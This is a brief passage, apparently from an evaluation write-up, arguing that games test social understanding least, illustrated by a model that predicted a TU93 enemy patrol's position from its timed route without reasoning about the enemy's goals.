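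The games test social understanding the least. Some things in them act as if they had goals, but none of them talks, and a player may need to know little about them. For example, the model that listed the five rows of the TU93 patrol and timed its round trip could predict where the enemy would be without considering what it wanted or could see.
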